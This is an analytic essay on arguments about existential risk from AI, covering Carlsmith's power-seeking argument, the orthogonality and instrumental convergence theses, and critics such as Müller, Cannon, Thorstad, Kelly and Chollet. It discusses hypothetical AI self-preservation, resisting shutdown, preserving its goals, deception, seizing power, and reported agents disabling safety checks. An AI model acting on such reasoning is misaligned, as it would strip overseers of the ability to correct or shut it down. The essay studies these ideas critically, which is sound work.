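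Rao might accept all this. He later commented that dealing with a fully capable AI would "at best" be like dealing with sharks or the Covid virus, and so a matter for normal engineering. His examples of normal risks include killer drones, mistaken X-ray diagnoses and trading losses, but also nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world. A risk can therefore be normal in his sense and still be existential.

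His best point is that people who fear superintelligence may prepare for the wrong dangers. He compares them to sailors with a map marked "here be dragons", who pack spells when they should be getting ready for storms and sharks. A bad map can lead to bad preparations, but it doesn't make the sea any safer. For this reason, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments, reject those that treat our poor understanding of intelligence or consciousness as a reason not to worry.

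Pinker has a different objection, and he rejects step 2 entirely. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", which could apply to a machine. He thinks people who expect robots to take over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and he argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Natural selection gave some primates a drive to dominate, but a machine could be brilliant at solving problems without one.

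This is a good reason to reject the familiar story in which a computer becomes clever enough to resent its owners. But a machine might also take control of something because doing so helped with its task. MIRI compares such a machine to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. Bostrom argues that a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire more resources and remove threats to itself (an instance of what he calls instrumental convergence). Pinker's point about primates gives us no reason to doubt this argument.

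### What Bostrom and Russell mean by intelligence

Bostrom had dealt with Searle's objection in the book Searle was reviewing. He writes that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a note, he adds that he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. Unlike Searle, he believes it could, but he writes that this "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". MIRI points out that Searle's review mentions neither passage.

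In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, calls people and machines intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. He treats perceiving, thinking, learning and inventing as contributions to acting successfully. By this definition, a machine that succeeded equally well without thinking would be just as intelligent. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends.

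Russell worries about machines that succeed at the wrong thing. If a machine's objective covers only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose an office's control system has to keep the rooms at 20 degrees as cheaply as possible. In winter it costs money to warm fresh air from outside, so the cheapest setting lets in none. The system achieves its objective, but the stale air gives everyone in the office a headache.

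Russell's real-world example is social media. An algorithm that selects posts to get as many clicks as possible can show people what they like. But it can get more clicks by making people more predictable, and Russell says that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. He also blames such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, a far bigger claim than the example needs. The algorithms he describes aren't very intelligent by any definition, and they don't think as we do.

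Russell says there is no need to suppose that a machine becomes conscious and invents its own objectives. He thinks a highly competent machine and people who can't state exactly what they want are enough to guarantee catastrophe. This is too strong, because a superb chess program with a badly stated objective can't hurt anyone unless someone connects it to something dangerous. Catastrophe therefore requires further conditions, but thinking like a person isn't one of them.

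A critic can also accept that machines are intelligent but deny that they are dangerous. Holl (2024), in *The content intelligence*, concludes that present AI systems are intelligent to some extent, but argues that no AI would be an inherent threat to humanity without human-defined goals. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Russell's argument, which is about machines that get their goals from humans.

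### The argument without the word

Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, hardly uses the word "intelligence". When he calls something more intelligent than humans, he means it is better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He invites readers who dislike the word to substitute that list.

The systems that worry him have three properties:

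- *Advanced capability.* They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* They make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Their models are good enough to work out what would follow from gaining or keeping power, for example what would happen if people tried to turn them off.

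A system can meet these conditions without being an AGI or a superintelligence. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table lists the words in each step that we normally use for human minds.

| Step | What would make it true | Psychological words for machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | Progress in engineering | "plan", "objective", "awareness" |
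| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | Profit, competition and usefulness | None |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but look attractive to use | The difficulty of controlling objectives | "seek" |
| 4. Some of them do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | How the systems behave | "seek" |
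| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | Whether people can stop them | "seek" |
| 6. That would be an existential catastrophe | What we value | None |

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps are true at about 5 per cent. He gave step 1 about 65 per cent, which implies about 8 per cent for the other five together (0.05/0.65). By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He called these numbers subjective and highly unstable, but they show that he can seriously doubt the argument without doubting that machines can be intelligent.

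All six steps still work without the word "intelligence". Without it, though, we can't take the shortcut of arguing that AI's success in mathematics shows it is becoming more intelligent, and that it will therefore soon be better than us at persuasion. We would need evidence that the first ability leads to the second. GPT-6.2 Astra's ideas about spanning trees are evidence about its ability to do mathematical research, but much weaker evidence about whether it could persuade a general to do something. Rao's complaint about stretching vague traits applies to that shortcut, and anyone who makes Carlsmith's argument should avoid it.

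### "Goal", "plan" and "deceive"

A critic may suspect that the words in the table's last column still assume human psychology, even if "intelligence" no longer does. Carlsmith partly shares this suspicion. He says that his model for planning is a certain kind of human thought, such as working out how to travel from New York to San Francisco or how to cut down a tree safely. He also says that if arguments like his mislead, the muddiness of these concepts is one of the most likely reasons.

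He solves this by requiring only that a machine do something close enough to human planning for us to predict its behaviour in the same way. AlphaGo qualifies as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose moves, but it has no strategic awareness because its model contains only the Go board. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't qualify as planners. Nor does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to achieve an objective of its own.

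We say that a route-finding program "plans" because it compares possible routes before choosing one, as a person would. The word seems fairly safe here. If we close a road, the program picks another way to the same destination, and we can predict this without supposing that it wants to get there.

The word "goal" is riskier. It can simply mean the result that a machine's actions tend to bring about, but a person with a goal usually still has it the next day, cares about it and dislikes anyone who gets in the way. If we train a machine to collect coins in a game, we may say that its goal is to collect coins, and then expect it to want coins in every setting and to resist being retrained. Its behaviour so far may not justify either expectation. Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that a system's objectives stay the same in all circumstances or concern the long term. But steps 4 and 5 describe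 power-seeking that does enormous damage and then grows, so some aims would have to last long enough to cause that. The ordinary meaning of "goal" doesn't show that they would, so we need an argument about how machines learn.

"Deceive" has a similar problem. When a woman deceives her husband, she intends him to believe something false. A poker program bluffs because betting on some weak hands wins more money on average. It can do this without any idea of what a belief is, and its opponents still lose money. We might conclude that a person who deceives us is a liar and stop trusting what else they say, but we would be wrong to distrust what the program prints about the rules just because it bluffs. To find out whether a system would mislead us about something else, we have to test it on that.

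Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication, argues in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that our habit of treating computers as agents is a greater danger than any future superintelligence, because we already act as though computers believe and desire things. Even someone who doubts his ranking can agree that the habit causes trouble. For example, a manager who thinks of a program as a loyal employee may give it more access than its record justifies.

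The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described AI as agency without intelligence, which lets us talk about what machines do without crediting them with minds. In a letter answering Searle, who had reviewed his book, Floridi wrote that ordinary devices outdo us at more and more tasks despite being "no cleverer than a toaster". They can do this largely because we have rebuilt the world to suit them. A warehouse robot, for example, doesn't need to understand what a shelf is if every shelf has a barcode. Floridi agrees with Searle that machines can't think or know, but he considers this much less pressing than what our surroundings are "gradually enabling them to achieve".

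In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi mocks people who fear superintelligence as the "Church of Singularitarians", though he thinks the disbelievers, whom he calls "AItheists", are mistaken too. Yet his view that machines can act without thinking undermines the critics' argument, because such machines can also do harm without thinking. It also suggests that the danger depends on what we let machines control. Knight Capital's software could lose $440 million only because stock exchanges accept orders from computers. Likewise, a future system could do harm by running a power grid only if we connected it to the grid, and we can decide not to.

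This is only partly comforting, because machines can also act in places that we haven't prepared for them. GPT-6 Astra learned to win games that came without instructions, so it needed less preparation than a robot that reads barcodes. Those games were still on a computer, but much of the world's money, messages and machinery can now be accessed through a computer too.

Some critics think we imagine machines resisting us because we project our own motives onto them. *Lemoine Syndrome* attributes the fear that AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged to our own evolved selfishness, and adds that AI is just following orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok". This may well explain why the fear comes so easily to us, but Russell is worried about an algorithm that runs amok while following orders.

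In 2026 companies and news organisations reported several cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions. We don't need to settle whether these systems think to see from the reports that they can do things their operators didn't want. But the reports don't show that the systems had humanlike motives, or even lasting aims. Suppose an agent disables a safety check while repairing a program. It may have misread its instructions, in which case clearer ones should stop it. Or training may have rewarded finished tasks so strongly that it removes whatever is in the way, in which case it should leave the check alone when the check doesn't slow it down. If it still disables the check when the check doesn't slow it down, and keeps doing so when the task changes, we have much better evidence of an aim that could bring it into conflict with us.

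## Does the argument for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Carlsmith hardly uses the word "intelligence", but an older and better-known argument for AI risk uses it in both of its premises. The first is that machines may become far more intelligent than people, and the second is that a machine's intelligence does not limit what goals it can have. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the word means different things in the two premises. If they are right, people who fear AI have made a mistake about intelligence, though not the mistake of equating it with human thinking.

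### Any goal, but the same few means

The premise about aims is called the orthogonality thesis, a name from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom thinks more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, he thinks nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and making as many paperclips as possible.

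A chess program helps show why people find this plausible. It gives each position a number and searches for moves that lead to high numbers. If we put a minus sign in front of every number, the same search will be just as good at finding ways to lose.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also explains in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build.

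Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same means. They have a reason to survive, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it still exists. They also have reasons to acquire resources, improve their abilities and keep their present goals. Bostrom avoids calling these "drives", a word that suggests urges. Most people have a reason to file a tax return, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but they don't feel an urge to file one.

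Together, the two ideas imply that a clever machine won't necessarily want what we want, and that whatever it wants, it may have a reason to stop us from switching it off.

### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon set out the argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

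They accept both premises if we read each one charitably. But they think step 1 is about general intelligence, which is competence across the wide range of things people can do by thinking, including reflecting on their goals. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains of interest, makes it sound like a human with more ability. Step 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which concerns only the means to a goal. Bostrom uses the word that way when he introduces the orthogonality thesis, and Legg and Hutter's definition is also instrumental.

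An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. For example, if anyone who is mad should see a doctor, and my neighbour is mad at me, it doesn't follow that my neighbour should see a doctor.

Someone might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of a superintelligence, and another part might change its goals, just as a driver may refuse to go over a cliff even though the engine would take the car there.

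To repair the argument, we need a single meaning of "intelligence" that makes both premises true. Suppose we choose general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. People also change their goals for moral reasons. A machine that greatly exceeded us in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. A defender of the orthogonality thesis could say that the machine couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly, so the thesis would need substantial new arguments.

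If we choose instrumental intelligence instead, the orthogonality thesis is safe, but it is no longer obvious why the machine would be dangerous. AlphaZero plays Go far better than any person and threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it could play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. In Müller and Cannon's account, the computer may even conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to win. To reach that conclusion, it has to stop treating chess as only moves on a board and consider the wider world. Müller and Cannon call this moving between "frames" and regard it as a feature of general intelligence.

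### The foot soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An AI would have to be more like the general to threaten humanity. But they ask why an AI that can rethink its task this freely wouldn't also rethink its final goal.

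Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved Go program. People who fear AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and could plan to rob a bank so that it can bribe its opponent. But it supposedly couldn't think "Some goals are better than others", or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon list four thoughts that the program supposedly could have and ten that it couldn't, and say that the line between them seems arbitrary.

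The general is a poor example of what they need, though. She gives up the battle to win the war, which changes her plan but not her final goal. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to adjust their plans like this routinely. To reflect on her final goal, she would have to ask whether the war was worth winning, and someone can be a brilliant general without ever asking that.

Another of their examples has the same weakness. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide to let the child win. He takes a wider view than a chess program, but he cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began. An AI would need a wide view of the world to be dangerous, and AlphaZero doesn't have one, but a wide view wouldn't necessarily give an AI better goals.

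### Häggström's paperclip maximiser

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. Even skill in moral reasoning could help a machine make paperclips, for example by helping it persuade a judge in a dispute about a factory. A machine could therefore be as broadly competent as Bostrom's definition requires and use all of that competence to pursue whatever goal it has.

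Häggström then considers the four ways a defender could argue that a superintelligence would keep its goals. He rejects the idea that it couldn't reflect on them, since people can. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goals but not act on the new ones, because in AI a system's goal is what it acts towards. He thinks it would probably reflect on its final goals sometimes, but he leaves open how often. His main claim is that it would rarely or never revise them.

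Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible evaluates whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges both options by how many paperclips they would produce. It keeps its current goal because it would make fewer paperclips if it spent its time preserving ecosystems.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Bostrom's example is an agent that adopts the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. In both cases the agent adopts a new goal because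 doing so serves its old one.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it gave up making paperclips for that reason, it had never been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

This answer could explain away any change of goal, because whenever an agent gave up a final goal after thinking about it, we could say that its real goal had been something else. Häggström later admits that there is "a bit of circularity" here, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind. His answer also leaves open the practical question of whether people will build machines that stick to making paperclips or machines that keep looking for a worthier goal.

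### Considering a thought and being moved by it

Häggström's reply to the AlphaGo+++ example depends on two meanings of "accessible". A claim may be accessible to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that it can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that we can. But intelligence also helps us reject false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

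One of the supposedly forbidden thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. Häggström points out that this is false if "utility" means the number of Go games the program wins. The program would then reject the claim because it is intelligent, not because its intelligence is limited.

Commenting on the forum LessWrong as VCM, Müller explained that he and Cannon meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense, as pleasure and the absence of pain. The claim is much harder to deny on this reading. But Häggström had already considered one version of it about pleasure and suffering, and another about the Ten Commandments. He thinks the program could work out that both were true and still go ahead, because its only goal is to win at Go.

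In the same comment, VCM wrote that readers need only agree that such claims are worth considering, whereas "the orthogonality thesis says that one cannot consider this". This misreads Bostrom's thesis, which is about the goals an agent can have and doesn't restrict what it can think about. AlphaGo+++ could have all fourteen thoughts on the list, and we would still need to know which of them would affect its actions.

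Müller's other comments are more modest than the paper's critics sometimes assume. "We do not say that there is no XRisk", he wrote, using the forum's abbreviation for existential risk. He admitted that he and Cannon had no theory of goals and had left instrumental intelligence "somewhat under-defined". He also asked people who rely on instrumental intelligence to explain what it would be in the machines we are creating, not just in the theory of rational choice. The request is reasonable because Häggström's paperclip maximiser comes from that theory.

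### Does reason forbid giving up a goal?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenges the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that when an agent abandons a goal, it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will stop caring about the wall overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. On the first day she has the goal and paints. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal. She never seems to neglect a goal that she has at the time.

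A critic who used this example in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she chooses something that will prevent it. The critic seems right if Marian wants a blue wall, but not if she only wants to paint for as long as she feels like painting.

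A machine could be built to evaluate every possible future by its current goal, in which case it would resist changes to that goal. It could also be built to evaluate each moment of the future by whatever goal it will have then. One commenter pointed out that a machine of the second kind would have an incentive to give itself very easy goals, which would make it less useful but perhaps also less resistant to having its goals changed. A defender of the paper agreed that AIs might keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. So the first kind of machine, which Häggström describes, is plausible, but a machine could be intelligent without being of that kind.

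### What if there are moral facts?

Häggström concedes that his argument would fail if three controversial claims in philosophy were all true:

- *Moral realism.* Some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone wants.
- *Moral cognitivism*, in the sense he needs. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which claims these are.
- *Moral internalism*, again in a strong sense. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what is right will do it.

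Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligence that started out with the goal of making paperclips would discover that killing everyone to make them was wrong, and would no longer aim to do so. He is sceptical about this but doesn't rule it out.

Some writers find it more likely that greater intelligence would lead an AI to better values. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that something ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Its author puts the chance that the thesis is true at about 50 per cent. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But it also points out that people can break moral laws, unlike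 physical ones, which is why we can blame them. If so, being a moral agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

Even people who believe in moral facts often doubt that knowing them is enough to make someone act. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that such knowledge is enough, and 45 per cent favoured the opposite view. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists. If so, multiplying the two percentages would overstate the share who accept both views.

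Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't protect us. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice without ever feeling motivated to follow it. They say that when she tells us "I ought to help", she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because a genuine one would move her. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would say that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

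This works against internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Häggström's three conditions are stronger, because they include the claim that intelligence is enough for real moral knowledge. Bostrom had questioned that claim in 2012, suggesting that an agent could be excellent at finding means to its ends but lack some other faculty it would need to fully understand moral facts.

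Müller and Cannon could object that an agent without that faculty wouldn't be superintelligent, since ethics is certainly a domain of interest. They might be right about what the word means, but a machine that could outdo us at science, strategy and persuasion would be no safer if it didn't meet the definition.

Objective morality might not favour our survival, either. Häggström, citing Bostrom, notes that if pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. (Bostrom suggested that we might keep the Milky Way for ourselves and give up nearly all the other galaxies.) Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

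Häggström concludes that uncertainty about morality reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that his three conditions hold, in which case we would be safe, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if they don't. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 0.10, or 7 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but the risk would be zero only if we were certain that the three conditions hold, or if there were no risk without them.

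### Understanding what people meant

Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell had a similar disagreement on the Munk Debates podcast, over Russell's claim that trying to build true AI is among the greatest existential risks we face. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we meant by an incomplete instruction. In her view, a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so we shouldn't call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to state what we mean by "good" in a single objective.

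The article suggests that Russell and Mitchell used "intelligent" in different senses. Russell meant able to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful.

But Mitchell's point about common sense can also be true in Russell's sense of "intelligence". A machine that constantly misunderstood people would be bad at achieving most goals that involve them. Russell can accept this, because knowing what people want is different from wanting it. A con man is more dangerous the better he knows what his victim hopes for. One reader of *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* makes a similar comparison with people who discover what their parents wanted them to want but keep their own desires.

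Mitchell made a deeper objection in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). She argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert goals. In people, at least, intelligence is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine's goals would have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing.

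Mitchell is talking about what we are likely to build, so the logical possibility of a pure intelligence doesn't refute her. But her view is only mildly reassuring. Human goals develop through upbringing too, and some highly intelligent people grow up to be cruel. If she is right that we can't simply insert goals into a machine, we also have no simple way to make sure its goals are good.

Large language models have made this question less abstract, because they learn about human values from the same text they learn everything else from. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He thinks that if we asked a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, there is no chance it would suggest human flesh as a raw material.

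Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tried something similar with GPT-4o. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked the model whether it would do the same if it were a superintelligent computer with this goal. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

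These examples suggest that an advanced AI is less likely to do something terrible because it took our words too literally. They are weaker evidence about what it would be motivated to do, since someone with bad intentions could give the same answers. Heylighen also assumes that the texts are unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, but many crime novels contain them. Later training with rewards can also shape a model's aims, and Dung points out that engineers can train even a capable system to pursue a very crude reward. Some game-playing systems learn to move in circles indefinitely because this earns points.

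Dung leaves open whether engineers could use any reward they liked to train a system that solves a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only certain rewards work, intelligence and goals aren't completely independent in practice. This would support part of what Mitchell and Heylighen believe, but it wouldn't show that the rewards that work also make a system safe.

Another of Heylighen's arguments uses the same problem about frames as Müller and Cannon. He argues that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to consider everything that might get in its way, including hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and every possible way of dealing with each one, so it would never finish. Language models avoid this because they have learned what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks they learned it along with our values. But it is possible to learn what is relevant from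 people without adopting their values. A burglar learns to look for alarms and dogs instead of listing every possible obstacle, and he can learn this from people who disapprove of burglary.

### Every machine or only some?

The argument for AI risk requires only a realistic chance that some machine will be capable enough to overpower us and have aims that conflict with our survival. It doesn't require the orthogonality thesis to hold for every goal and every level of intelligence. Similarly, we can show that cars are a danger to cyclists by showing that some drivers are reckless, without proving that any level of driving skill can go with any degree of recklessness.

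A reader told Müller that most people who worry about AI think it *could* escape human control, not that it definitely *would*. Müller replied that the stronger claim was perhaps not required, "so the argument has a different shape". We can weaken the claim about goals in the same way.

Others have already defended weaker versions of the orthogonality thesis. *Arguing orthogonality published form* argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that if we can build human-level AI, we can build it with a very wide range of goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong thesis, which is supposed to hold in every environment, from a weak one, which requires only that each combination of intelligence and goal be possible in some environment. Cases like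 the ultimatum about Kebnekaise refute only the strong thesis. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the thesis is roughly that training a system to be very good at finding ways to achieve goals doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't refute this last version, because it doesn't show that every sufficiently capable machine would reflect on its goals and end up with safe ones. Their evidence is that people can reflect, but people who reflect don't all reach the same conclusions, and some reach terrible ones. Müller recognised this gap in the forum discussion, where he wondered whether a machine's reflection would resemble ours and said that he and Cannon had perhaps assumed that its results would not be random.

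However, the lack of a guarantee that a superintelligence would have good goals isn't evidence that it would probably have bad ones. The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence whose goal is to be kind as well as one whose goal is to make paperclips. The argument from instrumental convergence, that agents with many different goals would seek power, is supposed to show that the danger is more likely.

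Thorstad thinks it doesn't show enough. He separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals, the second and stronger claim is that many of them would pursue it, and the third, much stronger, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might also have several goals that limit one another. Or it could have a slightly wrong goal, such as caring a little too much about whether people drink green tea, without being willing to sacrifice humanity for it.

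This is a serious objection to the view that nearly every advanced AI would seek power over us. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that some systems do so.

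## Does being better at thinking give power over people?

Even a machine that sought power over us would be dangerous only if it could get it. People who fear AI often assume that a machine much better at thinking than we are could outwit or overpower us. But a chess grandmaster has no power over the people she beats, and the cleverest person in an office is rarely the boss. Several critics therefore accept, at least for the sake of argument, that machines may out-think us, but doubt that this would give them much power over us.

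### Waiting for the cells to grow

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He argues, for example, that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about every published paper. Someone has to do experiments, which take months or years because living cells grow at their own pace. Likewise, physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

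Kelly argues that simulations can't remove the need for the experiments, because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers have to check the simulation against the real thing, which they can do only as fast as the real thing happens.

Kelly accepts that AI will significantly speed up science. The size of the speedup depends on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose a research project is 80 per cent thinking and 20 per cent waiting for experiments, and a machine does the thinking 1,000 times faster. The project now takes 0.8/1,000 + 0.2, or about 0.201, of its original time, making it only about five times faster. If waiting made up 2 per cent of the project, it would be about 48 times faster.

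Yudkowsky made a guess of this kind in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster and who could experiment only on computers, and thought AI might then progress 50 times faster. By the same arithmetic, they would have to spend less than 2 per cent of their time waiting. That seems optimistic, given how long large models take to train, though Yudkowsky expected the researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

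Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Yudkowsky illustrates this with coin tosses. According to a rule named after the mathematician Laplace, after M heads and N tails the probability of heads on the next toss is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). If the first twelve tosses are HTTHTTHTTHTT, with four heads and eight tails, the rule gives 5/14, or about 36 per cent. A person who notices the repeating pattern is almost certain that the next toss will be heads. Someone who began by assuming that every sequence was equally likely would still say 50 per cent, even after a thousand heads in a row. How much can be learned from the same tosses therefore depends on how one reasons about them. So even if a machine needs some experiments, it may need fewer than we do.

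Nobody knows how many experiments a better thinker would need to understand ageing. But the charge of thinkism, which is overrating what thought can achieve without experiments, is a stronger objection to people who expect AI to cure cancer very quickly than to people who fear that it will outwit them. A fraudster can talk someone out of their savings without doing any scientific experiments, though he does need practice on real people. A chatbot with millions of users could get plenty of that practice in a day.

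### Chollet's hairless ape

In 2017, two years before he defined intelligence as efficient learning, Chollet argued against Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He thought that people who believe in it imagine a brain in a jar, which someone could improve without changing anything around it. In his view, what a mind can do depends on its body, upbringing and culture. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild can't acquire language when they return to civilisation, and that a person born 10,000 years ago with great natural ability would never have learned to read.

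Chollet concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, in a human body in our world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. He argued that if a better brain were enough, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving problems everyone else thought unsolvable, and taking over the world.

Barack and Jaegle (2022) similarly argue in *Extended Intelligence* that an agent has intelligence, which they define as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, only together with a context. That context may include other agents, language and technology, and performance generally changes when it does. For example, an excellent lawyer who moves to a country with a different language and legal system may be unable to win a parking dispute.

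All this could be true without making a superhuman AI any safer, because it won't develop cut off from human culture. A language model is trained on more of our culture's writing than anyone could read, and companies then connect it to the internet and to tools people have already built. If surroundings matter as much as Chollet says, such a model has much of what the genius of 10,000 years ago lacked.

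Yudkowsky's argument about high IQs is weaker. He compares people to cars of the same make and model, with engines of slightly different sizes. Einstein didn't have a brain 100 times larger than average, or 10,000 times faster. We therefore can't infer much about a machine that differed from us by that much from the fact that geniuses don't rule the world, just as nobody could have inferred from the smartest chimpanzee that humans would never walk on the Moon. This removes one reason to think a superhuman machine would be harmless, but it doesn't give us a reason to think the machine would succeed in gaining power over people.

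Yudkowsky's positive evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a Google program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself. It used no records of human games and surpassed everything people had learned about Go over many centuries. Human civilisation also taught itself, he says, so he doesn't see why a machine couldn't overtake us at scientific research in the same way.

Kelly's remark about simulations suggests why not. A computer's version of Go leaves nothing out, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days, and everything it learned also worked on a real board. Nobody can simulate an epidemic or an election that completely. We should expect machines to overtake us soonest where a computer can check the answer, as it can with many mathematical proofs, and later where we have to wait for results in the real world.

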